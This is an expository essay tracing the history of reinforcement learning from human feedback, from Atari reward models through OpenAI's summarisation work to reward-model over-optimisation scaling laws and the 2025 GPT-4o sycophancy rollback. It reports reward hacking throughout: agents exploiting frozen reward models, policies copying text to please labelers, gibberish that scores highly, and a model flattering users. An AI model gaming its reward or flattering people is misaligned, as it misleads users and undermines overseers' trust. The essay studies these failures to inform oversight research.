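In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested this with a variant whose reward model learned only from comparisons gathered at the beginning of training. They used 700 labels on the robot tasks and 5,000 on Atari, and the variant performed poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. They concluded that human feedback generally has to be intertwined with RL rather than all collected beforehand.

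They attributed the failure to the agent's behavior changing as it learns. An untrained Pong agent probably misses most balls, so the early clips show many lost points and few won ones. A reward model trained on those clips can learn that missing is bad without learning much about winning. Once the agent can return every ball, it is in situations that no label covers. According to Leike and colleagues, the reward model then has to extrapolate and may predict too high a reward.

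The test is good evidence that late labels matter, but weaker evidence that people can "spot and correct" problems, because all the labels came from the synthetic oracle. The oracle reads the hidden score and can't overlook anything, whereas a person sees about half a percent of the play, in clips of under two seconds. A clip from the middle of an endless volley looks exactly like a clip from a good rally. A labeler would need to see it beside a clip in which the agent wins the point, which requires the agent to win occasionally.

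The frozen reward models of Ibarz and colleagues, which new agents exploited in three games, make a stronger case for continued feedback than the Pong test, where the reward model was trained only on a beginner's play. The frozen models came from the best of the completed runs, each after a schedule of 6,800 labels, so their training covered an agent's play from beginner to competent player. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents that trained alongside a changing reward model, even though a finished one might be expected to make learning easier. Apparently a reward model can be adequate for the agent it was trained alongside and still contain loopholes that another agent finds.

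Ibarz and colleagues also saw the correction happen in some runs with continuing feedback. Performance dropped for a time while the predicted reward rose, and then recovered. They compared the process to adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs chosen to fool it. The labels can close a loophole only after exploiting it has become a significant part of the agent's behaviour, so a period of bad behaviour comes first. They claimed only that keeping a person in the training loop is effective against reward hacking in Atari games, and here too the annotator was usually a program.

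### What "in the loop" meant

The researchers of 2017 and 2018 used "human in the loop" to mean a person who helps train the agent, whereas today the phrase often suggests a person who approves an action before a machine carries it out. Ibarz and colleagues describe a person who has an intention for the task and communicates it through demonstrations and comparisons. The agent acts first, and the person may later see a second or two of what it did. The 2017 guide told contractors not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation.

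A person cannot stop an action in this arrangement. A crash in Enduro does no harm, so the agents could make every mistake before anyone objected. By contrast, Ibarz and colleagues cite work by William Saunders and others, also from 2018, that used human feedback to block unsafe actions rather than to learn a policy directly. Once training ends, the policy can act without the reward model or the labelers. The "human oversight" in the 2017 abstract is supervision of learning, and it gives no protection when a trained system later meets something new.

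### Labels within half an hour

For their work on GPT-2 in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues kept the idea of labelling during training. The company Scale AI supplied the labelers. A schedule fixed how many labels the researchers wanted before the policy wrote its nth text:

labels wanted = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n / 2,000,000)²)

Here N₀ is the number of labels collected before training, N is the total, and 2,000,000 is the number of texts in a run. Halfway through the run, the bracket equals 0.75, so three quarters of the remaining labels should have arrived. If the labelers fell behind, training paused. The system kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for them and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run.

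OpenAI reported that labellers typically had to judge a text within about 30 minutes of the policy writing it. Because of this, a bug in the labelling, the reward model or the policy training broke the whole system, and often the researchers could find it only by temporarily switching off live labelling. Scale checked its freelancers by including questions on which several trusted labellers had already agreed. Those questions used texts from the original GPT-2, so they came to look different from the real ones as the policy changed. By the time the checks exposed a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers.

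The researchers blamed this hurry for their failure to notice that labelers were rewarding summaries that merely copied sentences from the source. The model learned the labelers' shortcut even though people were in the loop throughout.

It is not clear that live labelling was worth the trouble. On two tasks of continuing a story in a given style, policies trained with and without it performed about equally well. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with live labelling 71 percent of the time according to the introduction of Ziegler and colleagues' paper, but 64 percent according to its results table. For summaries of news articles, they preferred it 65 percent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues considered live labelling necessary for their best summaries. They acknowledged, however, that the gap on ROUGE, an automatic score of word overlap, might be largely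 noise, since they could rarely afford to repeat a run.

### A sign error overnight

One incident from the same project shows how a person could see bad behaviour and still be unable to correct it. While tidying the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy was trained to write the texts labelers would like least. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model kept writing natural English. The labelers had been told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening it had to continue was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

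More labels wouldn't have helped. Labelers could influence the policy only through the reward, and with its sign reversed, more accurate labels would have trained the policy more precisely toward the worst texts. Labelers choosing between four texts also had no way to report that all four were obscene. The researchers proposed letting any labeler stop a training run, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets a factory worker halt the assembly line. This would have given labelers their first direct control over training, but over nothing else, and the paper includes it only as an afterthought in a list of lessons for future work.

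### Batches, and two meanings of "offline"

Ziegler and colleagues planned to collect labels in batches next time. They would gather a large set, train the reward model, freeze it, train the policy, then gather more labels on the new policy's outputs. Stiennon and colleagues did roughly this in 2020. They said they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample in each batch and chose what seemed best at the time. They trained each new reward model on all the labels collected so far.

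The two papers use "offline" to mean different things, so a reader could easily but wrongly conclude that the 2020 team adopted the method that had done worse in 2019.

| Paper | Its term | What labelers compared | When the reward model changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Online | Mostly texts from the current policy | 19 times during the policy's training |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Offline | Texts from the original language model only | Never, once policy training began |
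| Stiennon and colleagues | Offline | Batches from several sources, including newly trained policies | Between policies, after each large batch |

The 2020 paper uses "offline" for what the 2019 paper calls "batched". People still see what training has produced and can vote against it, but their votes affect the next policy instead of the one being trained.

This seems to clash with the warning from 2017 that feedback must be intertwined with RL. The blogger nostalgebraist raised the puzzle in *on learning to summarize*, a LessWrong post written when the 2020 paper was new. A commenter answered that the 2017 method had no KL penalty to keep the policy from overfitting to the reward model, and guessed that larger models also learn rewards that generalise better. The first point is persuasive. The penalty keeps the policy's texts close to the kind that labelers have already judged, and the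 Pong agent had no such constraint. When Stiennon and colleagues weakened the penalty far enough, the frozen reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. But Ziegler and colleagues also used a KL penalty, and their offline summaries still did worse than their online ones. The rest of the answer is probably that labels collected in batches are much less static than those in the Pong test, which all came from the beginning of training.

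With the deadline gone, Stiennon and colleagues had time to train and support the labelers. New recruits received paid training that showed them, for some comparisons, which summary the researchers had picked and why. The team answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers. They paid by the hour rather than by the comparison, which removed one reason to rush. Labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before reading the post, so that they would notice ambiguities the post would have cleared up. They agreed with the researchers much more often than labelers had in 2019.

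The cost had risen far above $36. Stiennon and colleagues reported thousands of labeler hours for a set of about 65,000 comparisons. Even if the total was only 2,000 hours, each comparison took nearly two minutes, against a few seconds for a pair of game clips, and the labour would come to $14,500 at the minimum wage used in 2017. Reinforcement learning for their larger model took about 320 GPU-days, compared with one for an Atari agent. Computing and labour had both grown by a factor of hundreds, so oversight may have remained affordable relative to the total cost, but only for an organisation with a large budget. The budget did not cover an equal quantity of good human-written summaries to train on, which would have been the natural way to test whether comparisons were a better use of the money.

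The 2017 requirement was for a method that untrained users could work with. The labelers were still not specialists in machine learning, but they now had onboarding, regular feedback and months of practice. Good labels for text had turned out not to be cheap.

### When another model gives the labels

Researchers had used programs to give feedback in place of people since the first experiments, but only to run more tests. A program was a poor substitute for human feedback in a 2019 experiment by Ziegler and colleagues. They trained one policy on a classifier that had learned to recognise positive product reviews and another on 5,000 human comparisons. Labelers preferred the cheerful story continuations from the policy trained on human comparisons 77 percent of the time.

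By 2025, a language model could judge the comparisons itself. For the helpfulness reward in DeepSeek's R1, another of the company's models picked the better answer in all 66,000 pairs. Five years earlier, OpenAI had paid people for thousands of hours of work to make almost exactly as many comparisons. R1 shows that AI feedback could replace human comparisons for a whole reward model, but it is one model from one company, so it doesn't show how many developers had done the same. The 2026 recommendations of RLHF for subjective tasks also don't settle how many of the comparisons should come from people.

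AI labels almost completely solve the cost problem, and they could make continuous feedback practical again because a model can answer within seconds at any hour. But they don't supply what Leike and colleagues wanted from the person in the loop unless the judging model rejects the same behaviour a person would. In 2018, the remedy for reward hacking was to keep collecting new labels. DeepSeek's researchers instead limited how long they used the preference reward.

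## Why the work moved from games to language

In autumn 2018, about four people on OpenAI's safety team were trying to move the method from games and simulated robots to text. One of them, Daniel Ziegler, explained why in *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a podcast episode for engineers who might want a job like his. He said the team had solved only toy tasks so far, and nobody there cared about making agents do backflips. They cared about real problems, and he saw working with natural language as a step towards those. He admitted that the team had nothing groundbreaking yet, but thought starting early would give it more time to make its safety ideas work.

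### What language was supposed to add

In a paper published the following September, Ziegler and colleagues argued that reward learning had so far dealt with fairly simple simulated environments, but that people will probably need language to give a machine a complex goal, because they express much of what they value in words. It would be hard, for example, to teach a machine what a promise is by comparing two-second video clips. Ziegler and colleagues also argued that an agent that can report back in words can help a person judge it more accurately.

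In its post on the same work, OpenAI said it wanted to move towards "machines talking to humans" because it believed this was key to extracting information about human values. It also called language necessary for debate and amplification, two proposed methods for supervising stronger systems.

Geoffrey Irving, who led the language project, had made a similar case six months earlier in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). He considered natural language the most important domain because people use it to discuss abstract ideas, especially subtle moral ones. His group had used images for its machine-learning experiments on debate only because images were easier.

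These arguments cover three uses of language: a machine can write text for people to judge, people can tell the machine what they want, and the machine can explain itself to its judge. The 2019 experiments tried only the first. A labeler read four texts and gave the number, from 0 to 3, of the best one. Ziegler had told Wiblin and Harris that the agents might also take feedback in natural language, but the ones in the paper did not. So the experiments could show whether the method worked on text, but not whether people convey values better by talking to a machine than by pressing a button.

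Daniel Filan raised a similar point in a later interview, *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022). He asked Irving whether the aim was to use language to learn about human preferences or to use human preferences to improve language models. Irving replied that he expected aligning any strong system to require language, whatever the system was for. A researcher would therefore have to work on language plus some task, and choosing a language task would leave fewer things to work on. This is a sensible reason for choosing a test bed, but Irving gave it three years after the 2019 documents, which don't mention it.

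### From a failed prototype to a team

The fullest account of how the project came about is also a recollection, Christiano's 2023 post. He wrote that when he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he had considered testing the idea only with simulated feedback, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more compelling. He then meant to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018 and to have an early amplification system running on a language model by about the end of that year.

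Christiano remembered a first attempt in mid-2017, when Alec Radford helped him build a prototype on LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads a text one piece at a time. The results didn't look promising enough to scale up. Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time. According to Christiano, Irving wanted to begin with human feedback and then go beyond it with debate, and was more convinced than Christiano that language was the most important domain. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models. The team had to build much of its own infrastructure because other people at OpenAI were still developing GPT-2. The first paper came out more than 14 months after Christiano's original deadline.

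Interviews from the time support parts of this account. Ziegler made his remark about four people in November 2018 and added that a group of that size was new for the safety team, where one or two researchers had usually handled a project. Irving clearly expressed his conviction about language in his 2019 interview. The only source for the failed prototype is Christiano's memory.

Irving gave Filan a different explanation of the timing from the one in the paper. He said that he, Christiano and Amodei had been working out safety algorithms as thought experiments and small mathematical models. Many of these involved people and machines talking a problem through, and eventually the three could learn more only by trying them in real language. If both men remember correctly, the team moved to language mainly because of what it wanted to build next. The 2019 paper mentions those plans, but a reader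 could easily take them for a remark about future work.

### Starting from GPT-2

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes by drawing one token at a time. Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which had already learned to predict text from the web. The Atari agents of 2017 could begin by pressing buttons at random, but a language model that picked tokens at random would almost never write a sentence worth comparing with another.

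The reward model also started as a copy of GPT-2, since scoring text requires language ability. The researchers replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then scaled the scores so that texts from the original GPT-2 averaged 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 2 therefore means that the reward model rates a text well above GPT-2's usual output.

The researchers asked labelers to choose the best of four texts because labelers spend much of their time reading the article or story, and considering four continuations then takes little longer than considering two. With four terms in the formula, a text that scores 1 when the others score 0 has a 2.72 / 5.72 probability of being chosen, or about 0.48, compared with 0.25 for a random pick.

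An earlier version asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which should carry more information. But good labelers used the scale differently from each other, and the same labeler's scores drifted as the policy's writing changed. When most scores were 7s and 8s, a labeler could also get past the quality checks with a simple strategy.

### What the KL penalty is for

If r is the reward model's score for a text, and π and ρ are the probabilities that the policy and the original GPT-2 give it, the reward after the KL penalty is

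R = r − β × log(π / ρ)

Suppose that r = 2 and β = 0.1, and that training has made the text e⁵ (about 148) times as likely as it was under GPT-2. The logarithm is 5, the deduction is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and R = 1.5. The researchers used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. With β = 0.03, the deduction in this example would be 0.15.

The deduction grows only with the logarithm, so a policy can still change a lot. Ziegler and colleagues give an exact formula for the policy that maximises R, which writes each text with a probability proportional to ρ × exp(r / β). If two summaries are equally likely under GPT-2 and one scores 0.1 higher, the best policy with β = 0.1 writes the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often. If the gap is 1, the ratio is about 22,000. But a string of nonsense that is e¹⁰⁰ times less likely than an ordinary sentence under GPT-2 has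 to score 10 points higher to be equally common.

To see what would happen without the penalty, the researchers trained a policy to maximize its score from a classifier that predicted whether product reviews were positive. The policy continued every story opening printed in the paper with the same text, which repeated words such as "instantly" and "easily". The classifier rated this text 99.97 percent positive. When the researchers replaced the penalty with a bonus for variety, the policy still produced gibberish, though it was different.

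The gibberish run shows one purpose of the penalty, keeping the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. The penalty also preserves some variety in what the policy writes. In the story tasks, labelers judged only style, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The human comparisons therefore conveyed only part of the goal, and the rest came from how GPT-2 already wrote.

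### Cheerful and vivid stories

In the first two tasks, the policy continued a short excerpt from a novel by up to 24 tokens. Labelers picked the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. In a typical continuation from the untuned GPT-2, someone asks whether he can help. In a continuation from the model trained for cheerfulness, the constable smiles and waves them in, his eyes twinkling.

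On 1,024 new excerpts, with three labelers voting on each, labelers preferred the model tuned on 5,000 comparisons to the untuned one 88 percent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 percent for description. Using 20,000 comparisons made almost no difference, since labelers chose the 5,000-comparison model over the 20,000-comparison one 48 percent of the time for cheerfulness and 47 percent for description. In 2017, teaching an agent a single Atari game had taken a similar number of human judgements, 5,500. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that style needs little data because models like GPT-2 can learn to recognise sentiment from very few examples.

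"Enough" here means that further labels did not make people like the results better. In a controlled test with a smaller GPT-2 and a simulated labeler, the policy needed 20,000 to 60,000 answers to do nearly as well as one trained directly on the hidden reward. Cheerfulness is also simpler than the complex values that were supposed to justify the move to language. The results do show that a few thousand choices can steer a large language model, which the team could not have assumed after the failed prototype.

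### Summaries that copy

Irving later told Filan that the team chose summarisation because it seemed closed. A summary depends only on the article, so a labeler can check it against the article without knowing anything else. One set of texts came from Reddit, where people often end a long post with a short version marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read), and the other from CNN and the Daily Mail. For each set, the main model trained on 60,000 comparisons and never saw the human-written summaries that came with the texts.

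Labelers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones 96 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 percent for news. Ziegler and colleagues called these results "more worrisome" than their others, and found that the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source.

The table shows this copying alongside the results of the researchers' own accuracy check. They read summaries of 30 texts from each source and counted how many made only claims the text supported. The "supervised" models were first trained on human-written summaries.

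| Model | New sentences, news | New sentences, Reddit | Accurate, news | Accurate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 91.7% | 96.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Comparisons only | 2.5% | 29.0% | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Supervised | 83.6% | 96.9% | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Supervised, then comparisons | 69.6% | 94.0% | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

The model copied selectively. It began its summary with the first three words of the source for 28 percent of Reddit posts and 78 percent of news articles, but those figures fell to 0.2 and 1.4 percent when the source opened with filler, such as "hi" or "okay" on Reddit. However, the untuned GPT-2 also rarely copied such openings, so the researchers could not tell whether the reward model had learned anything about good summaries beyond giving copied text higher scores.

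They offered two explanations. Copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and labelers had instructions to mark down information that did not appear in the text, but none to mark down copying. GPT-2 sometimes copied without being trained to, those summaries were accurate, and training reinforced the copying. This explains why the model copied, but not why people preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. OpenAI's post attributed that preference to the labelers' wish to work fast. Anyone can check within seconds whether a summary copies, and the authors believed that many labelers picked the one that did.

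The researchers disagreed with the labelers and judged the human summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. That judgement is generally fair, but it doesn't always hold. The first Reddit example in the paper is a long, heartfelt post about a singer, and its human summary reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A conscientious labeler might well prefer three sentences copied from the post to that summary.

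### Whose preferences the model learned

The optimisation had worked, in that the reward model predicted what labelers would pick and the policy learned to write it. OpenAI opened its post by saying that the models had matched the labelers' preferences, "though those preferences did not always match our own". In the 2017 documents, the argument for replacing a programmer's formula with human judgement was that the formula might miss what the programmer wanted. Here human judgement missed what the researchers wanted in much the same way, because the labelers had taken a shortcut in following the researchers' instructions and the model was rewarded for learning it.

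The two groups seem to have differed even before the policy learned to copy. The researchers measured how often two people picked the same text out of four, using texts from the untuned GPT-2:

| Who | Cheerful stories | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
| Random choice | 25% | 25% |

Labelers agreed with the researchers at least as often as with one another on the stories, but on the summaries they agreed more with one another, as one would expect if they shared a standard that the researchers did not hold. The differences are small, with margins of up to 5 points, so this is weak evidence at most. Some of the disagreement also reflected honest differences in judgment, since one summary may be accurate but clumsy and another fluent but incomplete. Even the researchers, who knew what they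 wanted, agreed with one another only about 60 percent of the time.

More labels of the same kind would have taught the model the labelers' standard more exactly. The main evaluation could not reveal the problem either, because people from the same workforce both trained the model and judged it. With Atari, the researchers could look up the hidden score. Ziegler and colleagues had no such score for summaries, and they warned that a good result from the same labelers shows only that the model fits those labelers. A better sign of the problem came from comparing the model with a crude program that copies the first three sentences of any text. Labelers preferred the program's output to the trained model's 55 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 60 percent on news.

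The researchers thought it might help to ask labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it, instead of asking which summary is best. Two people who disagree about the worst fault may still accept that the other has found a real one. This would have brought back people's use of language to explain what they want, which the experiments had left out. The 2020 project kept the comparisons and worked much more closely with its labelers.

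### Capability, safety and "don't lie"

Ziegler and colleagues ended their post by claiming that reward learning for language matters for both capability and safety. Their capability argument was that supervised learning only teaches a model to continue text written by people. When the model writes on its own, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes, and it hasn't been trained to recover from them. The problem grows with length, which is why they considered dialogue an especially good use for reward learning. Reinforcement learning scores text the model has produced itself, so it can penalise mistakes that never occur in the human examples. They also argued that automatic scores are too crude to supply that reward.

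The accuracy counts seem to support this. Supervised models often swapped names or combined several sentences into a false statement, while the model trained only on comparisons rarely did. But it avoided these errors by no longer writing its own sentences, which makes it an odd kind of gain in capability.

OpenAI's researchers wrote that, for safety, reward learning lets "important criteria like 'don't lie'" enter training. A programmer cannot easily write a formula for whether a summary is true to its source, but a person can read both and object to an invented fact. The labelers' instructions included a version of this rule, and the resulting model's summaries were accurate for 55 of the 60 texts. The researchers presented truthfulness as the advantage of copying from the source.

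The last row of the accuracy table is a harder test of the idea. That model had first learned from human summaries to use its own words, before the same training on 60,000 comparisons. It kept paraphrasing, and its accuracy barely changed, from 19 to 20 out of 30 on news and from 8 to 11 on Reddit. With so few texts, neither difference means much. In these experiments, the comparisons made a model truthful by teaching it to copy. There is little sign that they taught it to tell true statements from false ones, which labelers who were checking mainly for copying could hardly have done.

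The rule told labelers to reject anything that was not in the text, even if it was true. Irving later concluded that summarisation is not closed after all, because the best summary may use outside facts to explain jargon or convert a currency. Under the 2019 instructions, labelers should have marked down such additions, even when they were correct and helpful. Irving told Filan that this conclusion was one motive for his later work at DeepMind on models that look up evidence and quote it. A person judging a model that uses outside facts needs some way to check them.

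The paper's other safety claim was that the work was a step towards debate and amplification. It conceded that language models were unlikely to be ready for the full versions of those methods, and its experiments did not try them.

By 2022 Irving was more uneasy about the overlap between capability and safety. Filan asked whether such research might make the problem worse by making AI more powerful, and Irving mostly agreed that the worry was relevant. An algorithm that learns good behaviour from a small amount of human judgement also makes a system more capable. He thought the work was worthwhile only if people's ability to understand and oversee AI kept pace with its power, and he accepted that it risked speeding up progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). In the 2019 post, he and his co-authors had listed the gain in capability simply as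 a reason to do the work.

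## Replacing rough measures of quality in language models

The 2019 models had learned to copy sentences, which the labelers liked but the researchers did not want. A year later, OpenAI tried summarisation again with a larger budget and a more specific criticism of how language models were trained. Researchers usually trained a summariser to predict human-written summaries, then graded it with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. Stiennon and colleagues considered both the training objective and ROUGE rough proxies for quality. They wrote that they wanted to train on objectives closer to "the behavior we care about", which for this task meant writing summaries that people judge to be good.

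### Imitating human summaries

In ordinary supervised training, a model reads a post and predicts the human-written summary one token at a time. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If a person wrote "my boss fired me" and the model gave "boss" a probability of 0.1, the penalty for that word is 2.3, whether the other 0.9 went to "manager", which would be harmless, or to "sister", which would be an invented fact. Training on many examples does make false words less likely, because people mostly write true ones, but it puts no more weight on getting the facts right than on predicting which synonym a Reddit user would pick.

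The objective also rewards a model for giving some probability to every summary in the data, including the bad ones. A perfect imitator of Reddit users would occasionally write a summary as garbled as their worst. OpenAI's blog post gave the subtler example that a model trained to predict what a person would say might make up facts when it is unsure. Presumably, the people it imitates could state things plainly because they had read the text they were summarizing, and the model learns their confident manner without always having their knowledge. Making the model choose only its most likely words often helps but can lead to repetition.

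### Counting shared words

ROUGE scores a summary by counting the words or word sequences it shares with a reference, which is a summary that a person wrote of the same text. In the simplest version, the score is the fraction of the reference's words that also appear in the new summary. If the reference is "my boss fired me for being late", the summary "my boss fired me for being honest" contains six of the seven words and scores 0.86, although it gets the reason wrong. "I lost my job because I kept turning up late" is correct, but it shares only "my" and "late" and scores 0.29. If the reference is itself a bad summary, a summariser can raise its score only by resembling it.

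Stiennon and colleagues measured how often ROUGE gave the higher score to whichever of two summaries their labelers preferred. It did so about 57 percent of the time when both summaries came from models trained by imitation. When both came from models trained on human feedback, which wrote better summaries, the rate fell to about 50 percent, no better than chance. The researchers also found that when they selected summaries by ROUGE score instead of with the reward model, quality as judged by labelers peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

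### What training on comparisons achieved

The researchers collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train policies with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Each policy first learned to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. RL then ran for a million episodes. In each episode, the policy summarised one post and received a reward. Labelers evaluated the policies by comparing their summaries with the Reddit users' own.

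Human evaluators preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summary 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model about ten times larger that had learned only by imitation. Learning from comparisons had improved quality more than a tenfold increase in size, but the models differed in more than their training objective. The larger one learned from summaries written by Reddit users, while the smaller one also learned from the judgments of people OpenAI had trained to recognise a good summary. The budget had ruled out testing imitation on good human-written summaries, so nobody can tell how much of the gap better examples would have closed.

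Length also explains part of the gain. Labelers tended to like longer summaries, and the models learned to write them as long as the researchers allowed. OpenAI reported that labelers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' 70 percent of the time, or 65 percent after adjusting for length. On a seven-point scale, labelers gave this model's summaries a perfect overall score 45 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the Reddit users' and 20 percent for those of a supervised model of the same size. But Reddit users aren't writing for graders, and OpenAI acknowledged that its models had probably not reached human-level performance.

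News articles were a better test of whether the models had learned to summarize in general or only to summarize Reddit posts. The articles, from CNN and the Daily Mail, were more than twice as long as the posts and in a very different style, and the researchers used none of them for feedback or RL. Stiennon and colleagues still found the summaries nearly as good as the human-written references. When they adjusted the labelers' ratings for length, the larger model's summaries scored above the references. Here too the human-written summaries were easy to beat, since labelers also preferred the first three sentences of each article.

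Tests of the reward model suggest that it had learned something the imitation objective gives little weight to. When the researchers reversed people's roles in a summary, for example by changing who fired whom, the larger reward model picked the correct version 97.2 percent of the time. When labelers improved summaries with small edits, it preferred the edited version 82.8 percent of the time, against 84.1 percent for a separate group of people. When the edits also made the summary shorter, it preferred the edited version only 62.6 percent of the time, against 76.4 percent for people, so it had exaggerated the labelers' preference for longer summaries.

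### Getting labelers to agree with researchers

All of this depends on what the labelers considered a good summary. The researchers judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. On a sample of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time (plus or minus 2 points), and researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time (plus or minus 4 points). That difference is too small to show that researchers agreed more with labelers than with one another. But the gap found in 2019, when researchers had agreed with labelers about summaries far less often than with one another, had disappeared.

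The researchers first read many summaries themselves so that they could explain what they wanted, then worked closely with about 80 contractors and tracked agreement throughout the project. Even so, the researchers disagreed among themselves on about a quarter of the comparisons. Carelessness may explain some of this, but many pairs probably had no settled answer for a reward model to learn.

### When a higher score meant a worse summary

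Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far a policy could raise the reward model's score before the score stopped matching people's preferences. They trained a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and had labelers compare the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As the optimisation got stronger, people's preference for the summaries fell while the predicted preference kept rising, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with what people preferred.

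In an example from OpenAI's post, a 28-year-old man asks Reddit whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. The over-optimised summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends with a profane plea to change a policy. The man had mentioned neither logistical reasons nor a policy.

The reward model had learned from a limited number of comparisons, mostly between fairly ordinary summaries, and its scores were good on that kind of text. RL trains the policy to produce text that scores highly, whether because the text is good or because the reward model overrates it. Early in training, there is plenty of room for real improvement. OpenAI found that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human references. A much higher score would imply that a summary was better than nearly all those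 written by people, and few comparisons could have taught the reward model what such a summary looks like. Beyond that point, most of the gain in score probably came from the reward model overrating the summaries.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect more carefully. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of texts, smaller reward models learned from 90,000 of those labels, and the researchers optimised against the smaller models. They could then look up the "true" score of any text. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π / ρ) over the texts the policy writes. When they simply drew n texts and kept the one that the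 smaller reward model scored highest, the true score followed

true score = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = a / 2b, and at twice that distance it is back where it started. For RL, the formula that fitted best was d × (a − b × log d), which gives a slower decline: the true score returns to its starting level at 2.72 times the peak distance. The researchers had chosen the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 texts, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

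Simple random error in the reward model can't produce such a decline. Suppose the model's score equals the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then, on average, half of any rise in the model's score is a rise in the true score, so more optimisation still helps. Because the true score fell, Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors must be of another kind. Errors that grow as the text gets stranger, as it did in the gymnastics summary, would explain the fall. In their runs, a KL penalty did no more than stopping training early would have done.

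More comparisons do help. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance, and that beyond this, more data gave higher true scores and less over-optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much help to expect. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

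√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use up. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. If the comparisons set it, doubling a set of 64,832 would raise the limit by only about 3 percent. The rule also closely fitted their experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, although a large reward model supplied those labels too.

Over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula Gao and colleagues found for RL also describes how often GPT-4, as judge, prefers these policies' output. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and might have made it worse.

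### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it flattered people and told them what they wanted to hear. The update went out on 24 and 25 April. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of OpenAI's two accounts, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

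OpenAI trains these models with RL on several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change had contributed, so the clicks probably played a part, but how large a part is unknown.

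OpenAI's tests before release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release checks measured flattery. OpenAI released the update based on the positive results and later called that the wrong decision.

In both this update and the gymnastics summary, optimisation raised a measured score while what OpenAI wanted got worse. However, people disliked the over-optimised summaries as soon as they read them, so more labels on those summaries would have corrected the reward model. The users who tested GPT-4o liked its responses, much as labelers in 2019 were content with copied sentences. Even a reward model that predicted every click perfectly would have rewarded flattery wherever users gave it a thumbs-up. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much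 focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That might work, but data on long-term satisfaction is much harder to collect than clicks.

### Whose preferences

OpenAI decided that its users' approval was misleading, and wrote that it was responsible for interpreting their feedback correctly. Stiennon and colleagues had taken a similar position in 2020. Their impact statement is about aligning algorithms with "the designer's preferences". The researchers decided what a good summary was and trained labelers to judge summaries by that standard, and the labelers agreed with them 77 percent of the time. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had asked for agents that non-expert users could teach, which sounds more like a person teaching a machine what that person wants.

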